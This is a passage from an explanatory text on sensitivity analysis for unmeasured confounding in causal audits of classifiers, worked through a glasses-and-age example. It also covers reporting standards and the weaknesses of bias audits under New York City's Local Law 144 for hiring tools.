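Sensitivity analysis is a middle option between assuming that no confounder is missing and assuming nothing. The auditor sets a limit on how strong a missing confounder could be, works out the range of effects this allows, and then raises the limit until her finding no longer holds.

The bias formula given earlier asks for the confounder's effect in its own units, which is awkward for a confounder that nobody has named. Cinelli and Hazlett rewrite it for linear regression using shares of variation:

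|bias| = √[R²Y × R²C / (1 − R²C)] × sd(Y) / sd(C)

Here R²C is the share of the variation in the concept, after adjusting for the recorded confounders, that the missing confounder explains. R²Y is the same share for the outcome, after adjusting for the recorded confounders and the concept. The two standard deviations measure the variation left in Y and C after these respective adjustments, so the auditor can compute them.

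In the photo collection, age explains 25% of the variation in glasses and all the remaining variation in the score. The standard deviations are 0.172 and 0.50, so the formula gives

√(1 × 0.2525/0.7475) × 0.172/0.50 = 0.20

which is the actual bias. With several missing confounders, the auditor can enter the shares they explain together, and the result is then an upper limit on the bias.

Cinelli and Hazlett also propose a single number for routine use, the robustness value. A confounder must explain at least this share of the remaining variation in the concept, the outcome or both to bring the estimate to zero:

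RV = ½ × [√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²]

where f is the estimate's t-value divided by the square root of the degrees of freedom. The t-value grows with the number of photos and the division removes that growth, so a larger collection does not make an estimate look more robust to confounding. For the raw difference of 0.25, f is 0.73 and the robustness value is 51%.

Even so, the estimate is five times the true effect. The robustness value measures how strong a confounder must be to remove the estimated effect entirely, and age is not that strong. Age explains all the remaining variation in the score, and a confounder that does so would need to explain 35% of the variation in glasses to bring the estimate to zero. Age explains 25%, so the effect is positive, but most of the estimate is bias. An auditor who wants to report the size of an effect should calculate how strong a confounder would have to be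 to reduce the estimate to the smallest size that matters. To do this, she multiplies f by the proportion of the estimate that would have to disappear.

These formulas are exact for linear regression. Chernozhukov and colleagues generalise them to flexible machine-learned estimators:

bias = ρ × CY × CC × S

CY² is again the share of the remaining variation in the outcome that the confounder explains. For the average effect of a yes-or-no concept, with recorded confounders X and unrecorded confounders U,

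CC² = E[1/Var(C | X, U)] / E[1/Var(C | X)] − 1

which measures how much more precisely the concept could be predicted if U were known. S is a scale factor computed from the data:

S² = E[Var(Y | C, X)] × E[1/Var(C | X)]

The last term, ρ, is the correlation between the errors that the missing confounder causes in predicting the outcome and those it causes in the weights on each example. Setting ρ to 1, its maximum, gives the worst case. In the photo collection, CY is 1, CC is 0.587 and S is 0.344, so the bias is at most 0.202, just above the actual 0.20.

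CY and ρ cannot exceed 1, but CC has no upper limit. An auditor therefore gets a useful range only if she can put an upper bound on how strongly the missing confounder predicts the concept. *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML* (2025) makes this point in an application at the travel company Booking.com.

Such limits have to come from knowledge of the subject. Chernozhukov and colleagues estimated how much eligibility for a 401(k), a US workplace pension plan, adds to people's savings. After adjusting for income and seven other variables, the linear version of their estimate was $9,002. They worried about unrecorded differences between employers, such as whether they match workers' contributions. From the largest typical match, they judged that such differences could explain about 4% of the remaining variation in savings, and they allowed for 3% of the remaining variation in eligibility. The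 bias could then be up to $4,196. With that bias taken into account, the lower end of the confidence interval was still $2,497.

### Limiting the odds

The marginal sensitivity model, which Tan proposed in 2006, limits how far the missing confounder can change the odds of having the concept:

1/Λ ≤ odds(C = 1 | X, U) / odds(C = 1 | X) ≤ Λ

The odds are the probability of having the concept divided by the probability of lacking it. As *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) notes, Λ = 1 means no unrecorded confounding. In the photo collection, the odds of glasses are 1 overall, 3.5 for older people and 0.375 for younger people, so any Λ below 3.5 rules out a confounder as strong as age.

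To turn Λ into a range of effects, the auditor uses the people with glasses to stand in for those without:

1. Give each photo with glasses a weight between 1/Λ and Λ, so that the weights average 1.
2. Choose the weights that make the average score as low as possible. This is the lowest score that the people without glasses could plausibly get with glasses on.
3. Combine it with the 0.43 observed for the people who do wear glasses.
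4. Do the same for scores without glasses, this time choosing the weights that make the average as high as possible, and subtract.

At Λ = 3.5, the lowest average for the first group is 0.23, so the average over everyone would be (0.43 + 0.23)/2 = 0.33 with glasses. Without glasses, it would be (0.18 + 0.38)/2 = 0.28. The smallest effect is therefore 0.33 − 0.28 = 0.05. Reversing the choices of weights gives the largest effect.

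| Limit on the confounder | Range of effects |
|---|---|
| Λ = 1 | 0.25 |
| Λ = 2 | 0.15 to 0.30 |
| Λ = 3.5 | 0.05 to 0.32 |
| Λ = 6 | 0.00 to 0.33 |
| No assumption | −0.375 to 0.625 |

An auditor who chose Λ = 2 would report a range that excludes the true effect of 0.05. The range reaches zero only at Λ = 6, so a finding that glasses raise the score holds for any confounder that changes the odds less than sixfold. The range in the last row is much wider because the no-assumption bounds allow any score from 0 to 1, while reweighting can only reproduce scores that occur in the collection.

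The main objection to Λ is that it limits the worst case. Suppose 100 of the photos come from an optician's catalogue in which 99% of the people wear glasses. Λ would have to be about 99, although those photos make up only 1% of the collection and can hardly change the average. *An average-case sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* (2022) limits the average change instead. Chernozhukov and colleagues argue similarly that the bias depends only on an average, and they show that Λ can be infinite even when the confounding is slight. For most audits, their limits are easier to defend. The advantage of the marginal model is that one number serves for many kinds of effect. *Sharp Bounds for Generalized Causal Sensitivity Analysis* (Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel, 2023) extends the model to concepts measured on a continuous scale, such as years of work experience, and to concepts that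 change over time.

For findings stated as ratios there is also the E-value, which VanderWeele and Ding introduced in 2017. If RR is the observed ratio of outcomes with and without the concept, and RR is above 1, then

E-value = RR + √[RR × (RR − 1)]

The photos with glasses score 0.43/0.18 = 2.39 times as high as the others, which gives an E-value of 4.2. A confounder could explain away the whole ratio if it were 4.2 times as common among photos with glasses and also multiplied the score by 4.2. Older faces are 3.5 times as common among photos with glasses, and age multiplies the score by up to 5. One number is below the E-value and the other above it, so the auditor has to combine them:

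largest possible distortion = (3.5 × 5) / (3.5 + 5 − 1) = 2.33

Dividing 2.39 by 2.33 gives a ratio of at least 1.02, and the true ratio is 1.18. Cinelli and Hazlett point out that the E-value is only approximate for differences, so it is poorly suited to a finding such as "glasses add 0.05 to the score".

### Hiding a recorded concept

With all these methods, the auditor still has to decide what strength is plausible. A common aid is benchmarking, in which she hides a concept she has labels for, estimates the effect again, and sees how far the estimate moves. If hiding the strongest recorded concept moves the estimate by 0.02, a missing concept might seem unlikely to move it by 0.20.

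This reasoning can fail even when the missing concept is exactly as strong as the hidden one. Cinelli and Hazlett simulated a recorded confounder X and a missing confounder Z that were independent of each other and had identical effects:

C = X + Z + noise

Y = X + Z + noise

C has no effect on Y. With X recorded and Z missing, the estimate is 0.50. Hiding X as well raises it to 0.67, a change of 0.17. Including Z would reduce the estimate from 0.50 to zero, but an auditor who saw only the 0.17 change might conclude that a confounder like X could not account for the 0.50.

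Comparing shares of variation instead of changes in the estimate has the same flaw. With Z missing, X appears to explain a third of the variation in C and a tenth of the remaining variation in Y. Using these shares for Z in the bias formula lowers the estimate only to 0.31. The correct shares for Z are larger, at a half and a third.

The gap has two causes. First, accounting for X leaves less variation in C, so Z explains a larger share of what remains. Second, X and Z are independent overall but dependent among examples with the same value of C, so if C is high and X is low, Z is probably high. Adjusting for C while Z is missing therefore makes X look less important for the outcome than it is.

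Cinelli and Hazlett correct for both. For the concept, if a missing confounder explains k times as much variation as the hidden one does,

R²C of the missing confounder = k × R²C of the hidden one / (1 − R²C of the hidden one)

In the simulation k is 1, and (1/3)/(2/3) gives the correct value of 1/2. The formula for the outcome is longer, and the software that Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett describe in *sensemakr* calculates both. With the correction, the simulated estimate falls to zero, as it should. With informal benchmarks, a researcher can be right about how the missing confounder compares with a recorded one and still underestimate the bias. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) finds the same weakness for a different set of sensitivity measures.

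*Calibrated sensitivity models* (2024) compares unmeasured with measured confounding from the start of the analysis, by limiting unmeasured confounding to a chosen multiple of the measured confounding. An auditor who suspects that several concepts are missing can also leave several measured concepts out of the analysis at once. *Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis for Unobserved Confounding with Survival Outcomes* (2025) does this, averaging the confounding over sets of variables of a given size.

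The corrections fix the arithmetic, but the auditor still has to choose k, and the hidden concept may be a poor guide to the missing one. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) stresses that benchmarks bound the actual confounder only under the strong assumption that it resembles the recorded ones. *Sensitivity Analysis for Clustered Observational Studies* (2025) cautions that benchmarking cannot rule out omitted confounders.

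Benchmarking against a labelled concept can miss most of the confounding. Suppose the photo collection has labels for smiling, and smiles are equally common with and without glasses. Hiding the smile labels leaves the estimate at 0.25, so the benchmark shows zero confounding, and assuming the hidden confounding is several times larger still gives zero. Yet age, which nobody labelled, accounts for 0.20 of that estimate. Cinelli and Hazlett warn that weak benchmarks make results look better, which gives researchers a reason to choose them.

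A benchmark is persuasive when someone can explain why a missing confounder is unlikely to be stronger than the benchmark variable. Cinelli and Hazlett studied whether being injured in attacks on villages in Darfur changed people's attitudes to peace. They used gender as the benchmark because the attackers targeted women for sexual violence but otherwise had little information about whom they were attacking. A confounder three times as strong as gender would have reduced the estimate from 0.097 to 0.03, which might no longer have been statistically significant. In the pension study, a confounder as strong as income could have overturned the result, but one a quarter as strong could not. Chernozhukov and colleagues argue that no unrecorded feature of employers is likely to matter as much as income when people choose jobs.

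Such an argument is seldom available in image audits, because annotators tend to label what is easy to see and name, so the recorded concepts are not a random sample of those that matter. In the chest X-rays discussed earlier, the recorded labels are diseases, while the missing confounder for the effect of a chest drain is how ill the patient was. Severity could matter more than any single recorded disease, and hiding the disease labels one at a time would not show this.

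## How should the uncertainty be reported, and when is an estimate good enough for an audit finding?

An auditor should report sampling error, label error, variation between analyses and unrecorded confounding separately. An estimate is good enough for a finding if the finding still holds after she allows for all four. How strict that test should be depends on how she plans to use the result and on whether she can query the model or has only logged data.

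### What a confidence interval leaves out

Suppose the audit tolerates an effect of up to 0.10, and the classifier adds 0.05 to a face's score for glasses and 0.40 for older age. The raw difference in the 10,000 photos is 0.25. Adjusting for an age guess that is right 80% of the time lowers it to 0.19, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.184 to 0.198. An auditor who relied on this interval alone would wrongly conclude that the classifier breaks the limit, because the whole interval lies above 0.10 even though the true effect is 0.05.

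The interval covers only sampling error, and its width depends on what is being estimated. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes a language model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on all similar questions. Intervals for accuracy on all similar questions are wider because the benchmark is only a sample of them. A difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant for the benchmark but not for all similar questions.

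An audit that edits photos involves the same choice. Suppose glasses raise the model's output by 0.05 for younger faces and 0.15 for older ones, and the auditor makes perfect edits of 400 photos. She knows the average effect on those photos exactly, but that average has a margin of error of about 0.005 as an estimate for the population they came from.

The auditor should address label error separately because collecting more photos does not reduce it. If she corrects the estimate with a random hand-labelled sample, the corrected interval already includes this error. Otherwise, she should state the label error rates and how far they could move the result.

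Estimates vary between analyses because of the auditor's choices and the models she trains. Those models, such as the network that predicts age, have random seeds. The audited classifier's training seed doesn't matter when the audit is of one deployed classifier, since only that version is in use. If the finding is about a training method, that seed does matter, and the auditor has to test several trained versions.

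Agreement between seeds does little to show whether an estimate is confounded. Adjusting with any age guesser that is right 80% of the time and makes random mistakes gives an estimate of about 0.19, so she could retrain the guesser many times and get the same wrong answer. The retrained models in *A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation under Unobserved Confounding* also agreed on wrong answers.

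The auditor reports a sensitivity result for unrecorded confounding. She should not fold it into a single margin of error by the usual method of squaring and adding, because that method treats the errors as independent and random, while confounding shifts every estimate from the same data in the same direction. For a cautious range, she extends each end of the confidence interval outward by the sum of the largest label error and the largest confounding bias she considers plausible.

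### Standards from medicine and from AI measurement

Medical researchers have the most developed rules for reporting causal estimates from observational data. The closest model for an audit is the TARGET statement, a 21-item checklist that Cashin, Hansford and colleagues published in 2025 as *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial*. Researchers who follow it first describe the randomised trial they would ideally have run, then explain how they approximated each part of it with the data they had.

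For the glasses audit, the ideal trial would toss a coin for each person to decide whether they wear glasses in the photo, and then run the classifier. Writing this down forces the auditor to say who the people are, what "no glasses" means and which score she compares. Some items have no counterpart, such as the length of follow-up. Several others carry over directly:

- the assumptions behind each effect, with a reason for every variable in the adjustment
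- how much data is missing in every variable, separately for each group
- each estimate with a measure of its precision
- the results of all the sensitivity analyses, including the unfavourable ones
- how plausible the assumptions are, including the assumption of no unmeasured confounding.

Such a list is worth having. Hansford, McAuley and Cashin (2025), in *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions*, cite a sample of 200 observational drug studies from 2022, of which 70% had at least one bias caused by the researchers' own design. *Reporting of Observational Studies Explicitly Aiming to Emulate Randomized Trials* (2023) reviewed 200 studies that set out to imitate a trial and found that they often left out necessary information.

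A complete report can still describe a bad study. Cashin and colleagues did not design TARGET to judge the risk of bias, and they refer readers to tools such as ROBINS-I (2016) for that. Reviewers who use ROBINS-I rate confounding, missing data, measurement and other sources of bias separately. Audits should adopt its rule that the overall rating can be no better than the worst of these ratings.

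Official guidance on measuring AI systems covers less of the problem. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) gives the shared advice of government bodies from ten members, including the US, the UK and the EU. It advises evaluators to decide why they are testing before they choose a test, to define precisely what they are measuring, and to validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. All three recommendations apply to concept audits. However, the guidance mostly covers tests of what a model can do. It excludes the interpretation of results and tests of how a model tends to behave, which are closer to a bias audit.

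In January 2026, NIST released its own draft guidance for comment, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. One of the draft's three parts covers analysing and reporting results, but this guidance, too, is about benchmark tests. An auditor of concept effects therefore has to combine the medical rules on confounding with the AI guidance on measurement.

### A reporting form, filled in for glasses and age

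The form below does this. In the example, the auditor has logged scores but cannot query the classifier. She doesn't know how accurate the age guess is on these photos, so she can't correct for its mistakes.

| Line | What to state | Entry for the glasses audit |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and tolerance | The claim under test and the largest acceptable effect, fixed in advance | Does the classifier change scores by more than 0.10 because of glasses? |
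| Target quantity | Concept, contrast, outcome, population; total or direct effect | Average total effect of glasses versus no glasses on the score, for the people this collection represents |
| Causal graph | What comes before and after the concept | Age influences glasses and the image; glasses influence the image; the image determines the score |
| Concepts | Which have labels, which do not | Labelled: glasses. Missing: age, lighting and anything nobody has thought of |
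| Source of labels | Who or what made them, for which examples, with what error | Glasses: by hand, on every photo; a recheck of 500 random photos found no errors. Age: one network's guess, accuracy unknown |
| Estimator | The calculation, in one sentence | Difference in average score within each age-guess group, weighted by group size |
| Overlap | The smallest group in the comparison | 1,600 photos (no glasses, guessed older). Overlap on true age unknown |
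| Assumptions | Each one, and whether data can test it | Accurate glasses labels: tested. No confounding among photos with the same age guess: untestable here, and doubtful because the guess makes mistakes |
| Estimate and sampling error | Raw and adjusted, with an interval | Raw 0.25 (0.243 to 0.257). Adjusted 0.19 (0.184 to 0.198) |
| Label error | Largest plausible shift | Less than 0.01 from the glasses labels |
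| Variation between analyses | Range over seeds and reasonable methods | 0.19 with retrained age guessers; 0.19 with linear regression |
| Unrecorded confounding | Bias needed to change the finding, and how plausible it is | 0.09 would bring the estimate within tolerance. A confounder tied to glasses as closely as the age guess is could cause 0.10 |
| Permitted conclusion | The strongest claim that survives every line | Scores are higher with glasses among photos with the same age guess. The data do not establish an effect above 0.10 |

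The finding depends on the confounding line. The adjusted estimate is 0.19 and the tolerance is 0.10, so a leftover bias of 0.09 would be enough to bring the classifier within the limit. The true leftover bias is 0.19 − 0.05 = 0.14. The auditor can't know that figure, but she only needs to judge whether a bias of at least 0.09 is plausible.

One way to judge the leftover confounder is to compare it with the age guess, using the corrected benchmarks described earlier. If it explained as much of the variation in glasses as the guess does, and all the remaining variation in the score, the bias would be 0.10 and the estimate would fall to 0.09. This is the worst case for the score but a mild assumption about glasses, because true age is almost twice as closely tied to glasses as this benchmark assumes. The age guess is noisy, so it understates that relationship.

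The direction of the effect is better supported. To reduce the estimate to zero, the leftover confounder would have to be nearly three times as strongly associated with glasses as the guess is, and also explain all the remaining variation in the score. The auditor could reasonably report that glasses probably raise scores by some amount.

She could determine the size of the effect with little extra work, either by hand-labeling age on a random sample of photos and using the labels to correct the estimate or, if she gained access to the classifier, by editing the photos.

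Suppose she edits 400 of them and finds an average difference of 0.05. Reviewers check 100 random pairs and find two in which something other than the glasses has changed. With a sample that small, the true rate of flawed edits could be as high as 7%. Scores in the collection run from 0.10 to 0.55, so a flawed edit can shift a score by at most 0.45 if the edited faces stay in that range. The flaws could therefore shift the average by about 0.03, which puts the effect between 0.02 and 0.08. Unless the edits contain flaws that reviewers can't see, the classifier is within tolerance, even though the audit first seemed to show a violation.

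### Decision rules by purpose and access

The same estimate can justify one action but not another. The International Network gives the example of hiring, where a firm may care more about not missing strong candidates or more about filtering out weak ones. Auditors face a similar trade-off between missing problems and making false accusations, and the balance depends on the audit's purpose.

| Purpose | Queries with validated edits | Logged data only |
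|---|---|---|
| Screening for problems | Flag the concept if the range reaches beyond the tolerance | Flag it if the raw or adjusted estimate is beyond the tolerance, or if a plausible confounder could be hiding such an effect |
| Comparing models | Run both models on the same edited pairs and compare the effects | Compare only on the same inputs, and only with a reason to think the confounders move both models equally |
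| Alleging a violation | The whole range, including edit errors, lies beyond the tolerance | The same, after allowing for the strongest confounder that is plausible; otherwise report an association |
| Certifying absence of an effect | The whole range lies within the tolerance, overall and in each group that matters | Seldom possible |

Here "the range" means the confidence interval widened for every other line on the form.

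Screening can be lenient because a false alarm only leads to another test. The auditor should flag glasses based on the logged data, then run the edits.

Comparing two classifiers on the same photos cancels the bias from age only if both respond equally to age. The age difference between the photos with and without glasses is the same for both classifiers, but it biases the estimate more for the classifier that responds more strongly to age. Suppose a second classifier adds 0.10 for glasses and 0.10 for older age. Its raw difference is 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.15, against 0.25 for the first. A buyer who chose the classifier with the smaller raw difference would pick the second, even though glasses affect its scores twice as much.

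An advantage of comparing effects is that the auditor may only need their order. Toker and colleagues argue that order is often more robust than size and closer to how people use explanations. A method that halves every effect would be useless for checking a tolerance of 0.10 but would still rank the effects correctly.

An allegation needs the most care about confounders that exaggerate the effect. The glasses estimate fails the test when it comes from logged data alone. The lower end of its interval is 0.184, and subtracting 0.01 for label error and 0.10 for a confounder of the benchmark strength leaves about 0.07, which is below the tolerance.

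A strong finding is much easier to reach when the auditor can query the model, and she doesn't need access to its internal workings. Matton and colleagues designed their method for language models that an auditor can reach only through a public interface, where she sees a sample of answers but not the weights or the probabilities behind them. The right-hand column applies to an audit of last year's hiring decisions, which nobody can rerun.

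Certification needs results for separate groups, because an average near zero can hide large effects in opposite directions.

With logged data, the no-assumption bounds always have a width of 1, so they can never fit within a tolerance of 0.10 in either direction. An auditor could therefore certify the absence of an effect only by defending a tight limit on confounding. She might be able to do this if the concept had been assigned almost at random, but that is rare.

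### Why a near-zero estimate is weak evidence of safety

The bias formula applies whether or not an audit finds a problem, but people tend to forget about confounding when it finds none. In an earlier example, a different mix of ages exactly cancelled the effect of glasses. Confounding could also cancel an effect larger than the tolerance, and the auditor would then clear a classifier that breaks the limit.

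Careless work also tends to shrink the estimate, through random label errors or edits that leave the glasses in place. If the glasses labels were as poor as the necklace labels in CelebA, and their errors were unrelated to the score, an effect of 0.15 would appear as 0.06. Because these mistakes usually make a real effect harder to detect, whoever claims that there is no effect should have to show that the method would have found one.

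A planted effect can help with this. The auditor adds 0.10 to the classifier's output whenever a separate detector finds glasses in the photo, then repeats the audit. If the edits work, the estimate should rise by about 0.10. A smaller rise suggests that the edits leave glasses behind or that the detector makes mistakes. On logged data, a planted effect can expose bad labels but not confounding, because the auditor adds it to every photo with glasses regardless of age.

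New York City's rules for hiring tools show how false reassurance arises in practice. Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculation. For a tool that scores applicants, the auditor finds the share of each group that scores above the median and divides it by the share for the highest-scoring group to get the impact ratio. Many people compare this ratio with 0.8 because, as a rule of thumb, US regulators treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact.

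An impact ratio is an unadjusted comparison that can overstate or understate the causal effect, so it is at best a screening measure.

The rule requires the auditor to publish the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. She may leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, provided she gives a reason and still reports the group's size and rate. The rule does not require a confidence interval or a calculation of how much the people whose sex or race is unknown could change the result.

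In one of the rule's own examples, reporting only the impact ratio would hide uncertainty from both sampling and missing category data. Of 92 men, 54.3% score above the median, compared with 44.7% of 76 women. The impact ratio is 0.82, just above four-fifths, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.60 to 1.13. Another 15 people have an unknown category. If all of them were women, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.69 to 0.99, depending on their scores.

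The department's guidance for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), adds that the department has set no specific requirement for statistical significance and that the law requires no particular action whatever the result. It also forbids auditors to infer missing demographic data. This reasonably protects against bad guesses, but it also appears to rule out machine labels that an auditor has corrected with a random hand-labelled sample. Auditors still seem free to publish bounds and intervals as well, because bounds do not require guessing anyone's sex or race and the guidance describes its calculations as a minimum.

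In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits under this law that they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. In 83% of them, some applicants had no recorded race or sex, and in several, far more applicants lacked this data than had it. Where an audit disclosed the number of applicants with missing data, the researchers calculated how low each impact ratio could be if all of those applicants belonged to the group in question. This lower bound was under 0.8 for 70% of the ratios.

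That assumption is extreme, as Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge. When they assumed instead that the missing people had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the share of ratios that could still be below four-fifths fell to 28%. These bounds allow only for missing labels, so they would be too narrow for a claim about the effect of race or sex, which also has to allow for confounding.

Some of the audits could hardly have found a problem. The rule lets auditors use test data when they have too few real applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found cases in which the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Random scores will give roughly equal results for every large group, however the tool treats real applicants.

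Enforcement has not made up for these gaps. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller judged the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, partly because the city's compliance reviews were inaccurate.

### Could an auditee dismiss every finding?

A company that dislikes an audit could quote the form against it, because every estimate from logged data rests on an untestable assumption, and the auditor has written that assumption down. If admitting uncertainty is enough to discredit a finding, honest auditors will be at a disadvantage to careless ones, and companies will be able to avoid accountability.

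The form limits this tactic because it quantifies the doubt. In the glasses audit, the company has to name a factor that could plausibly account for 0.09 of the estimate, rather than say only that "there may be other factors". If it names age, both sides can check by labelling age on a sample of photos. A company that owns the classifier can also run the edits itself, which is little work for a few hundred photos. If it refuses to run them or to let the auditor do so, it is largely responsible for the uncertainty that remains, and a regulator can reasonably demand access.

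Sometimes the company will be right, as with the glasses classifier, which is within its tolerance. An auditor who had left out the confounding line would have accused its owner based on a very precise but incorrect estimate. If exposed, one such mistake would discredit later audits more than a page of caveats would.

The same form also applies to claims that a system is unbiased, and many of those would do worse. Gerchick and colleagues quote a vendor that claimed its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the published version didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had passed its standards even though demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Neither claim could meet the form's requirements on labels and missing concepts.

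The objection still applies to decisions that nobody can rerun. If a hiring committee favoured men last year and left only partial records, there may always be a plausible confounder, and some real discrimination will go unproved. Lowering the standard for allegations would catch more of these cases but also produce more false allegations. A better response is to attach milder consequences to weaker evidence. An association that remains after adjusting for the recorded qualifications may not prove a violation, but it can justify requiring the employer to keep fuller records, hand over the missing data and submit its current screening tool to tests with edited CVs.
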